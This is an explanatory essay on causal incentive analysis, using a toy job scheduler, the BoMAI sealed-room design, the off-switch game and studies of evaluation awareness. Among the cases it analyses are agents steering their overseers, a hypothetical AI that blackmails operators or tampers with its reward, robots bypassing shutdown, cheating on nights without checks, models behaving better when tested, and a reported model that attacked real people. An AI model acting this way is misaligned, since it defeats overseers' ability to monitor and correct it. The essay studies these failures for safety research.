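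Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, reaches the same relation by giving a value to each possible piece of evidence. In one example, a space agency sends a lander to Mars or Venus, with a 60% chance of success at either. A Mars mission is worth 50 if it succeeds and 10 if it fails, while a Venus mission is worth 100 or −10. Without more information, Venus is the better choice, with an expected value of 56. Evidence that the mission will succeed raises this to 100, a gain of 44. Evidence that it will fail makes Mars the better choice and lowers the expected value to 10, a loss of 46. The value of perfect information is the weighted average of these changes, 0.6 × 44 − 0.4 × 46 = 8, whereas the value of control is the full gain from ensuring success, 44.

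Information lets an agent choose the best response to whatever happens, while control also lets it prevent the worse outcomes. The extra value of control depends on how bad and how likely those outcomes are. If the operator interrupts only one night in ten, knowing the plan is worth 0.6 and controlling it is worth 1. Knowledge and control are worth the same when an agent that knows which case it faces can do equally well in every case. For example, if each kind of job earned 10 points on one kind of night and nothing on the other, a scheduler that knew the plan would always score 10, and control could not improve on that.

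The inequality compares how much each advantage is worth before subtracting what the agent gives up to get it. An agent may give up almost nothing to glance at a calendar, but could easily give up more than the extra 2 points to influence an operator.

### Why the inequality fails for the calendar

The inequality fails for an unread calendar, since reading it is worth 1 point and controlling it is worth nothing. The argument depends on the assumption that setting a variable to some value is as good for the agent as finding it there, which is false for the calendar. When the scheduler finds the evening blank, a quiet night is 80% likely and the long job has an expected utility of 8. If the scheduler blanks the evening by deleting the entry, a quiet night becomes no more likely, and the long job's expected utility is only 5.

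The plan causes both the calendar entry and the interruption, so the entry is informative about the interruption but has no influence on it. Ezawa's method treats evidence of an outcome as equivalent to control of it, so it would give the calendar a value of control of 2. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate the difference between evidence and control with income tax. A person would welcome permission to pay no tax, but learning that they will owe none may be bad news, since the likely explanation is that they lost their job.

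They also prove that finding a variable at its best value is worth the same as setting it there if the variable has no causes in the diagram, or if it screens off its causes from the agent's utility. The plan meets the first condition because nothing in the diagram causes it. The interruption meets the second because the plan affects tonight's work only through the interruption. The inequality therefore holds for both, but it doesn't extend to outside variables that merely share a cause with the agent's utility.

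### The plan before and the plan after

For a single decision, no variable can have both a value of information and an instrumental control incentive, because the first requires that the decision cannot affect the variable and the second requires that it can. An agent can appear to have both towards an overseer's plan only when the plan at two different times is treated as one variable.

Suppose the scheduler can now send the operator a message asking for an uninterrupted night. Each message costs 1 point of computing time and persuades an operator who had planned to interrupt in 80% of cases. A single decision, D, covers both the message and the choice of job. The plan needs two nodes:

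- P_before → P_after → X → U
- P_before → C
- D → P_after
- D → U

Without information, the scheduler does best to send the message and run the long job. It then expects 9 if the operator had planned a quiet night and 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 otherwise, which averages 8. If it knew the earlier plan, it could skip the message on quiet nights and expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. Knowing the earlier plan is therefore worth 0.5, even though the scheduler cannot change that plan.

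Comparing the two copies of the decision shows that the later plan has an instrumental control incentive. If the long job and the cost of the message stay the same, but the later plan is whatever it would have been without the message, the expected score falls from 8 to 4. Knowing the earlier plan is still not harmless, because the agent gains the 0.5 points by learning when the operator needs persuading.

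If messages were free and always worked, the scheduler would score 10 every night and a wizard could not raise that score. The later plan's value of control would then be zero, but the instrumental control incentive would remain. Value of control measures what further control would add, so a low value may mean that the agent already has all the control it needs.

Everitt and colleagues draw the same distinction in the 2021 paper for a system that recommends posts and aims to maximise clicks. The system has an incentive to know the user's original opinions, because they help predict which posts the user will click on. It also has an incentive to control the opinions the user holds after seeing the posts, perhaps by showing posts that arouse strong emotions and so make the clicks easier to predict. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model of the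 user's original preferences would predict, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

The equivalent for the scheduler would be to score it on the work that would have been finished under the earlier plan. Sending messages would then only lose it a point, and knowing the earlier plan would again be worth 2. The change removes the incentive to steer the operator but strengthens the incentive to know the operator's plan. It also requires an accurate record of that plan, because if the score used an estimate that messages could influence, the scheduler would have a reason to influence the estimate. Carey and colleagues also warn that removing the incentive to control one variable achieves little if controlling another leads to the same behavior.

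When an agent makes more than one decision, the same variable can be worth steering at one time and knowing at another. Suppose the scheduler sends the message at eight and chooses the job at midnight, and the later plan is made in between. The message can then influence the plan, and knowing the plan can help the scheduler choose the job. At midnight there is a 90% chance of a quiet night, and learning the plan is worth 0.6 points. Everitt and colleagues point out in their essay that treating the message and the job as parts of a single policy would make it impossible to tell which decision an incentive belongs to.

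The essay also describes an agent that behaves as if it had an instrumental control incentive, although the test finds none. In some machine-learning systems, one component, the actor, chooses actions, and another, the critic, scores them by predicting the reward they will bring. The actor aims only for a high score. Its actions change the state of the environment, but the state fails the test because the diagram has no arrow from it to the score. The actor still chooses actions as if it were trying to control the state, because the critic has learned which actions lead to reward. A scheduler that aimed only for its operator's approval could behave the same way if the operator approved proposals according to their expected results.

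## Does sealing an agent off stop it from modelling the outside?

The scheduler cannot steer its operator, because its diagram has no arrow from the choice of job to the operator's plan. With a real agent, someone has to build a barrier that prevents that influence. Cohen and colleagues designed such a barrier for the sealed-room agent described earlier, which they call Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. "Myopic" means that it aims only for reward in the current episode. The exact design cannot be run because it would need an impossible amount of computation, but they proved results about it.

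### The sealed room

At each step of an episode, BoMAI prints some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator's room has one door. Pressing the button that opens it ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

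Cohen and colleagues also sketch a building that they think a nation or a large company could afford. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals, and types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the structure. They even consider whether someone outside could track the operator by detecting the neutrinos that a human body blocks, about one every few years.

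Reduced to one episode, the causal diagram looks like this:

- W_before → R → W_after
- W_before → W_after
- A → R → U

W_before is the outside world before the door shuts, and W_after is the outside world after it opens. R is the room while the door is shut, including the operator. A is the text the agent prints, and U is its reward for the episode. The text can affect the outside world only through the operator, who later leaves the room, and no path leads from W_after to U. The agent therefore has no instrumental control incentive on W_after.

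### What the walls let in

The building stops information from leaving during an episode, but the operator still walks in with opinions, instructions and memories of the outside world. The path W_before → R → U is open, and the agent's text cannot affect W_before, so the earlier outside world passes the test for value of information. If the scheduler worked in a room like this and its operator chose the night's plan before shutting the door, the scheduler could not change the plan, but learning it would still be worth 2 points.

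Cohen and colleagues note that a sufficiently advanced agent would infer that the outside world exists, even without observing it directly. Changes between episodes would be evidence of it. In one of their scenarios, the operators learn that a convincing solution from BoMAI was faulty, and they return to the room with a better understanding of the problem. A model that left out what happened between the two visits would predict their behaviour badly.

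BoMAI's design relies on the agent's ability to model the outside. The authors prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes so that it can learn. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses BoMAI considers, so the agent has to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. BoMAI would also need knowledge of the outside to be useful. The authors expect that, given enough data about cancer, it would learn to predict the effects of treatments and could propose groundbreaking research.

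The same knowledge could help the agent influence the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail, in which the agent threatens to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The agent would not care about the damage, but it would have to know what the operator cares about to choose an effective threat. Cohen and colleagues do not think this is extremely dangerous, because the agent could carry out the threat only through the operator, who could prevent the damage by doing nothing after leaving.

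Wei Dai raised a less dramatic case in the online discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the post where Cohen presented an early version of the design. An operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the correct answer is yes, BoMAI gets more reward by answering no, because the episode ends if the operator leaves for the hospital. To work this out, BoMAI needs to know some medicine and how worried people behave, even though its goal doesn't extend beyond the room.

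### Rewards in a computer's memory

The rewards for an episode can still change after the door opens, although the diagram treats them as final. They are numbers stored in silicon, which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) call "a famously mutable substrate" in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, an extended version of their paper. The agent might wonder whether it could trick the operator into starting, after leaving, a process that alters the memory cell holding its reward.

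BoMAI has to learn a model of its world, and it could arrive at either of two. In the typed-reward model, its reward is whatever the operator enters, while in the stored-reward model it is whatever the memory cell ends up containing. The two make identical predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, so BoMAI cannot use ordinary experience to tell them apart. But an agent that plans with the stored-reward model has a reason to influence the outside world, because that model contains an arrow from W_after to U.

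Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal influence diagram with good properties does not by itself guarantee good behaviour. The designers' diagram describes what the agent's actions can achieve, but the agent acts on what it believes they can achieve. One commenter on the original post asked about the reverse case, where the box leaks but the agent believes it works, and whether that belief alone would provide some of the safety.

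### A penalty on memory

The authors' remedy is to bias the agent against models like the stored-reward one from the start. They represent each world-model as a program that predicts observations and rewards. Between episodes, the program can use unlimited memory. During an episode, it has only a fixed number of memory cells, ℓ, to work with. The model's prior probability, which is its probability before any evidence comes in, contains the factor

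β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1

so every extra cell makes the model less probable. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, since a program can use those to store information too.

Suppose β is ½ and the two models are equal except that the stored-reward model needs 20 more cells than the typed-reward model. The stored-reward model then starts out about a million times less probable. Later evidence does not change this ratio, because both models predict the same observations.

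The stored-reward model should need more cells because its reward depends on what someone later does to a memory cell. It must compute those outside events before it can produce the reward, while its memory is still limited. A model without this dependence can leave the outside world frozen during the episode, since the room and the outside world do not affect each other while the door is shut. It can then compute what happened outside after the episode, when memory is unlimited. An agent that believes the outside world is frozen sees nothing to gain from intervening in it.

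A frozen outside world can still include every detail up to the moment the door shut, which in the scheduler's case would include the operator's plan. In the long run, the memory penalty does not remove these facts, because a model without them predicts the operator less accurately and loses probability as evidence accumulates. The penalty targets the belief that the agent can benefit by changing the outside world, and the agent can still know about that world.

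### Eventual benignity

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model "benign" if its rewards for an episode match some feature of the real world that does not depend on any outside event influenced by the agent's actions in that episode. The typed-reward model is benign and the stored-reward model is not. Their "eventual benignity" theorem is

lim (β → 0) P(from some episode onwards, the model BoMAI plans with is always benign) = 1

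Designers can bring this probability as close to 1 as they like by making the memory penalty harsh enough. The theorem assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm. It also relies on the Space Requirements Assumption, under which any model that is not benign, but that predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour accurately enough, uses more memory during an episode than the true model does.

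The proof shows that, with enough experience, the model BoMAI considers most probable becomes accurate. If the penalty is harsh enough, that model also almost certainly ends up using no more memory than the true one. By the assumption, a model that meets both conditions must be benign.

The theorem gives no date by which this happens and no guarantee about earlier episodes. The authors argue informally that those episodes would probably be safe too, because the agent would soon learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

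Their evidence for the assumption is slight, as they acknowledge. They took ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard and, for each task, found the smallest neural network with an above-average score. Tasks with more variables tended to need wider networks, from 20 units for a task with 2 variables to 1,600 for one with 24. But a pendulum task with 3 variables needed only 8 units, and another task with 24 variables needed 400. They suggest comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, which would test the assumption more directly.

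Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether the design needed special treatment of memory. Commenting on the early version, which used a different device for the same purpose, he pointed out that a false model loses probability whenever it makes a wrong prediction about something the agent actually does. It could therefore mislead the agent into tampering only a finite number of times, and a theorem about what happens eventually would still hold. Cohen replied that the aim was a proof that didn't depend on the agent trying dangerous actions and learning from the results. This is an advantage if one successful attempt could do permanent harm. Christiano doubted that the device achieved it, because other false models could cause similar trouble.

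### Goals about virtual worlds

Another approach limits the agent's goal instead of sealing the agent off. Designers could run an AI inside a virtual world and give it a utility function that refers only to that world. For example, it might search a simulated library of drugs for ones that bind to a certain protein, and researchers could then test the best candidates in a real laboratory.

In one version of this proposal, the AI considers two hypotheses: that its model of the virtual world is exactly right, or that bits in that world sometimes flip at random. Interference from the real world would look like random flips to the AI. It can earn up to 1 point for its work if the model is right and gets 2 points if bits are flipping, but either score shrinks slightly the longer it waits before pressing a shutdown button. It therefore keeps working while it trusts the model and shuts itself down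 when it strongly suspects interference.

An AI with this goal has a reason to find out whether the outside world is interfering. Suppose completing the work earns the full point but takes long enough to reduce either score by a tenth, and the AI thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. Pressing the button immediately has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. Completing the work first gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2) = 1.35. If the AI knew which hypothesis was true, it would complete the work if its model was right and press the button immediately if not, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.45. Knowing whether there is interference is therefore worth 0.1 points, even though the work concerns only the simulation.

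This proposal followed an earlier idea for an AI that would know about the real world but disregard it. The AI's goal would be to find the best action that "machine A" could compute, and its designers would tell it that it was machine A. It could then assume that machine A could compute whatever it computed. The AI would avoid modifying itself, since a modification might make this assumption false. The flaw is that it would also try to stop anyone else from modifying it. That is a preference about the real world, and part of the AI might manipulate the real world to satisfy it.

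Another difficulty arises when real people take part in the virtual world. An AI that wants only to win an online shooting game could gain by finding out who its opponents are and using personal details to unsettle them in the game's chat. The opponents' lives outside the game affect how they play, and so can affect the score. One possible response is to define the AI's goal entirely within the game and reset the AI after every match. But the goal in this example is already within the game, and although a reset limits what the AI can remember and plan for, the opponents' outside lives can still affect the score during each match. Replacing the opponents with programs that nothing outside the game can influence would remove this connection.

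### Agents that cope with changes in their environment

Under each of these designs, the agent can still gain something by modelling the outside. Under some conditions, an agent cannot perform well without a model of its environment. Conant and Ashby's 1970 "good regulator theorem" proves much less than people often think. They take it to show that anything that controls a system needs a model to do it well, but under the theorem, a controller that does the same thing in every situation can count as a model.

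In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more informative result for problems with one decision and one utility. They consider an agent whose environment can change in many ways. Each change applies a fixed rule to a variable, such as setting it to a constant or reversing its value, regardless of the other variables' values. Some changes also hide observations from the agent. The agent knows which change has taken place and must choose a good policy without retraining. It must do so for every change of this kind, to any variable in the environment, and for random mixtures of these changes.

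The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect any of the environment variables that feed into the utility.
- No single policy is optimal for every probability distribution over the environment.

For almost all diagrams that meet these conditions, the agent's optimal policies determine the exact causal graph and the joint probabilities of all the variables upstream of the utility. The exceptions require finely tuned probabilities, for example where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never the average. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its policies determine an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model may lack some weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies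 under these changes.

The theorem is especially relevant to sealed agents because it assumes that the agent's decision affects the score but nothing else that the score depends on. The scheduler's choice of job meets this assumption. The scheduler can't influence those other factors through its choice, but if it copes with every change, it must still have learned what causes what.

A version of the scheduler example shows how the proof works. Suppose the operator sometimes forgets to carry out a planned interruption, so that it goes ahead with probability w. An observer can find out what the scheduler has learned about w by setting the plan to "interrupt" with probability q and to "quiet" otherwise, telling the scheduler q, and raising q gradually from zero. The long job has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − qw), and the short jobs earn 6, so an optimal scheduler switches to the short jobs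 when qw reaches 0.4. If it switches at q = 0.5, the observer can infer that w is 0.8 from the scheduler's choice of jobs alone. The proof uses switching points like this one to recover the rest of the causal model.

The scheduler must learn causes, not just correlations, because some changes break the correlations. For example, if someone has wiped the calendar, a blank evening no longer indicates a quiet night. A scheduler that had learned only the correlation would still choose the long job, while one that had learned that plans cause calendar entries would run the short jobs.

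Mainly to simplify their proofs, Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision affects none of the other variables that determine the utility. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. They also showed how to apply it to tasks with a series of decisions and a partly hidden state. An agent that copes with all these distribution shifts therefore has to learn cause and effect whether or not its actions can affect its environment.

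### Agents that achieve many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals. The environment has a finite number of states, which are fully visible to the agent, and at least two possible actions. The probabilities of moving between states do not change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, such as either repairing a machine or finding an engineer and then raising the alarm. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

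The agent's policy then determines an estimate of the probability P of every transition between states, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is optimal for goals of up to 51 subgoals, and at most 0.05 if it is optimal for up to 201. If the agent achieves goals of up to 201 subgoals at only a quarter of the best possible rate, the error is still at most 0.1. Achieving long goals, even unreliably, therefore requires a fairly accurate model of the environment. For rare transitions, the model's error can still be large relative to their probability.

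Richens and colleagues extract the estimates by giving the agent goals it can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The way it chooses indicates which is more likely to succeed. They tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the estimates still shrank at about the expected rate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

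A companion theorem covers agents that only need to be optimal for goals about the next state. Such an agent's policy puts no limits on what any transition probability could be, so the agent does not need to contain a world-model. Richens and colleagues call these agents "myopic", but BoMAI is myopic in a different sense, since it plans over a whole episode, which may have many steps. Their main theorem does not directly cover BoMAI either, because BoMAI has a single objective and sees only what the operator types. The main theorem also does not cover the scheduler, which cannot see the plan and has no action that turns a planned interruption into a quiet night.

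More recent work addresses some of these gaps. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the conclusion to agents that cannot observe the whole state, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns what an agent needs to make robust decisions under uncertainty.

An agent needs less causal knowledge to achieve many goals than to cope with many changes. If two variables always change at the same time, an agent can plan perfectly from the transition probabilities without knowing which causes the other. That knowledge matters once someone interferes with one of them, as with the wiped calendar.

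### What the theorems leave out

The 2024 theorem covers only variables upstream of the utility. If the operator's taste in music has no effect on the scheduler's work or on anything the scheduler observes, the theorem gives no reason to think the scheduler has or hasn't learned about it. The theorem also doesn't cover an unread calendar, because the plan affects the calendar but the calendar doesn't affect the score, even though reading it would be worth 1 point. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, a short early version of Ceriscioli and Mohan's work (2025), removes from the diagram any variable that is upstream of neither the utility nor the decision, because it plays no role in the task. That is reasonable while the scheduler can't access the calendar. If it finds a way to read the calendar, the calendar becomes upstream of the decision and has to go back into the diagram.

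The theorem also assumes a very capable agent. A scheduler whose operator never changes habits could do well by memorising one correlation. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can cope with fewer changes to have learned less complete causal models.

Even where the theorems apply, they concern what an observer could work out from the agent's behaviour. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that the 2024 result leaves open whether and how the agent represents the causal model internally. Richens and colleagues likewise do not claim that an agent uses its world-model to plan. The extraction method in the 2024 proof also requires unlimited, exact answers about what the agent would do. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments an observer would need if each revealed only one action sampled from the agent's policy.

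## Why would the agent model its overseers?

An agent that copes with many changes in its environment has to learn about whatever affects its score, and few things outside its domain affect the score as much as the people in charge of it. A thunderstorm can affect the scheduler's work only by cutting the power, but the operator can interrupt a job, correct it halfway through, inspect the results and decide how many points they deserve. Each of these powers adds a causal path from the operator into the domain. In the sealed room described earlier, the connection is even more direct. The operator types the reward, so anything that changes the operator's opinion can change the agent's utility.

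An agent can use the same information link to its overseer for different purposes. It can model the overseer to work out what an instruction means and what the overseer wants, so that it can obey. It can plan around the overseer, as the scheduler does when it keeps its long jobs for quiet nights. It can also predict when someone will check its work, and cut corners the rest of the time.

### Obeying a shutdown command

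Designers want an agent to have a response incentive for a shutdown command, but that incentive isn't enough. Everitt and colleagues point out that the graphical test can show whether an agent has an incentive to respond, but not whether it will respond appropriately. A scheduler that reacted to a shutdown warning by rushing through one last job would pass the test.

A shutdown button can also fail if the agent influences whether anyone presses it, or if the agent has copied itself and so continues to have influence after the shutdown. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) proves that an agent will not harm its overseer if the agent is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. Vigilance matters because even a perfectly obedient agent is no safer if nobody gives the shutdown command when it is needed.

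*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple game to explain why an agent that maximises expected utility would obey at all. A robot is considering an action and wants to do whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to that human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch.

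Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A well-informed human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for the human to decide has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot would do equally well if it knew whether the action was good, so the human's choice gives the robot information worth 4 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

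The result depends on how the robot models the human, because waiting is better only if the human pressing the switch is evidence that the action would be a mistake. If the robot thought the switch went off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the robot would do better to act at once.

People make mistakes, of course. If the human makes the right decision with probability r, whether the action is good or bad, waiting has an expected utility of

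0.6 × 10r − 0.4 × 10(1 − r) = 10r − 4

This exceeds 2 only if r is more than 0.6, which is the robot's own confidence that the action is good. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the same rule holds at higher levels of confidence, so a robot that is 95% sure should wait only for a human who is right more than 95% of the time. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car should not offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool.

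They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's worth follow a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its true worth, and a correction is any case where the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows as the robot becomes more uncertain and as the human's judgement improves. The second is the robot's expected loss if corrections were unrelated to the action's worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that a normal distribution and the original paper's pattern of human error are usually unrealistic. It extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

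### When the reason to obey disappears

A robot that is certain an action is worth +10 expects 10 from acting, and waiting for the human can't improve on that. If the human wrongly presses the off switch one time in a hundred, waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot has a reason to bypass the human. Making the robot as uncertain as possible is no solution, because in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justified was less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

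A more difficult problem arises if the robot can learn what the human wants in some other way. The paper that introduced the game acknowledges leaving this out. The robot might then have an incentive to disable the switch first, learn what it needs, and decide for itself. Suppose it can predict with 90% accuracy whether the action is good for the human. If it acts only when the prediction is favourable, its expected score is 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 10 = 5. Consulting a perfect human now adds 1 point instead of 4. If the human is also right only 90% of the time, and the human and robot make errors independently, the robot does best to act without asking whenever its prediction is favourable.

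The more an agent learns about its overseer, the less useful the overseer's commands may be to it. AI safety researchers call the extreme case the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their objections and has no reason left to defer, no matter how mistaken its conclusions are.

Two other objections concern the game's assumptions about knowledge. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that when a human and an AI system each see only part of the situation, the system sometimes does best to avoid shutdown, even if it is helping a perfectly rational human. For example, if private test results make the system 90% sure of an action, and the human can't see them and is right 80% of the time, acting has an expected value of 8 and waiting for the human has an expected value of 7. Ryan Carey argued in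 a 2018 paper, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that the incentive to accept shutdown can also fail when programmers make mistakes. If the true objective is missing from the possibilities the system considers, a shutdown command may not convince it to stop.

An agent with a local goal never has this reason to obey. The scheduler's utility doesn't depend on what the operator wants, which is a fact outside its domain. An interruption is no more informative to it than a switch that goes off at random, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare to lightning. Some of what the operator knows would still help the scheduler choose a job, such as that a disk is about to fail. But if the operator stops a long job because someone else needs the cluster, the scheduler loses 10 points and learns nothing that could make up for the loss. Designers who choose a local goal to limit an agent's ambitions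 will need some other way to make it welcome correction.

### Working differently when nobody checks

Suppose the scheduler now has to choose how to do a single job. Honest work scores 6. A shortcut that the operator would reject scores 9 if nobody checks the results and 0 if someone does. The operator checks on half of all nights, chosen in advance, and the scheduler can't change which ones.

Without information about the checks, the shortcut has an expected score of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 0 = 4.5, so the scheduler does honest work and scores 6. With information about when the checks will happen, it does honest work on those nights and takes the shortcut on the others, for an expected score of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 6 = 7.5. This information raises its expected score by 1.5 points, all of which comes from cheating on unchecked nights.

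This is almost the same calculation as choosing between long and short jobs, with 9 points in place of 10. The difference is that running a long job on a quiet night benefits the operator as well as raising the scheduler's score, while an unchecked shortcut leaves the operator with work that is worse than its score indicates. The value of information measures only the agent's gain, so it doesn't reflect this difference.

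The example also shows that an agent can do harm without controlling its overseer. No path leads from the scheduler's decision to the checks, so the checks have no instrumental control incentive. Yet the scheduler goes from never cheating to cheating half the time just because it has information about the checks. The operator would find this hard to notice, since the scheduler works honestly whenever someone checks and no inspection would catch it cheating.

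Imperfect information has less effect. The shortcut is worthwhile only if predictions that no check is coming are right more than two-thirds of the time. If the scheduler's predictions are right 80% of the time, its expected payoff is 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 6 = 6.6, a gain of 0.6, and one inspection in five finds a shortcut.

### When the overseer knows what the agent knows

The calculation so far assumes that the operator's habits stay the same whatever the scheduler can see. An operator who discovers that the scheduler can predict the checks may well change them. The simplest response is to check every night, which brings the scheduler back to honest work and 6 points. If that takes too much time, the operator might assign only simple jobs that have no shortcut and are worth 4 points.

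| What the scheduler can see | What the operator does | Scheduler's best policy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Checks half the nights | Honest work | 6 |
| When checks will happen | Doesn't know this, checks half the nights | Shortcut on unchecked nights | 7.5 |
| When checks will happen | Knows this, checks every night | Honest work | 6 |
| When checks will happen | Knows this, assigns simple jobs only | Simple jobs | 4 |

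In the last case, the scheduler loses 2 points because it can see the checks. Ignoring them wouldn't help, because the operator reacts to what the scheduler is able to see. A scheduler that couldn't see the checks would lose the same 2 points if the operator wrongly suspected that it could.

Free information can hurt here because Good's theorem, as noted earlier, doesn't cover an overseer who adapts. Everitt and colleagues suggest that the test for a single decision remains valid as long as nothing else adapts to the change under study. That assumption is often wrong for an overseer, though it is safe for something like a thunderstorm.

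The table also shows that the scheduler gains from the operator's ignorance. It expects 7.5 while the operator doesn't know what the scheduler can see, and 6 or 4 once the operator knows. The operator's belief about the scheduler therefore has a value of control, even if the scheduler can't influence that belief.

### How often models suspect a test

For an AI model today, the nearest equivalent of an inspection is an evaluation, in which developers or outside testers give it tasks to see what it will do. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being evaluated "evaluation awareness". If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results may be weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, just as the clean inspections are weak evidence about the scheduler.

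The highest recent figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before their release. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure includes cases where the model raised this possibility without concluding that it was in a test. A high rate in tests also doesn't show that a model can tell tests from real work, since a model that suspected a test everywhere would reach the same figure. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AISI post, that many of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening, some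 faster than they had expected.

Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of test awareness are connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how, or how much, awareness changes the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test could change a model's choice without making that choice any safer.

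Counting how often models say they are being evaluated can also miss many cases in which they recognize it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor correctly identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions.

Stated suspicion can also mislead in the opposite direction. In a July 2026 security test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.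 Its talk of simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than a belief that led to it.

### What models do with the suspicion

One informal experiment closely resembles the inspection example. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. This line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but cheating by the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single artificial task, and peralice calls the work, which took a couple of days, very tentative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, similarly reported that removing earlier models' awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it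 had the opposite effect.

Other evidence suggests that a model's beliefs about what the test is for matter more. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of what the inspection example would predict. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective raised its success rate substantially and telling it a wrong one lowered it.

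This fits with the value of information, because news of a test helps an agent score higher only if the agent also has some idea of what earns points. The scheduler gained from knowing about the checks because it already knew that a check would reduce the shortcut's score to 0. The results for Fable 5.2 may fit the same explanation, since the added line described what the test measured (behaviour) as well as announcing it.

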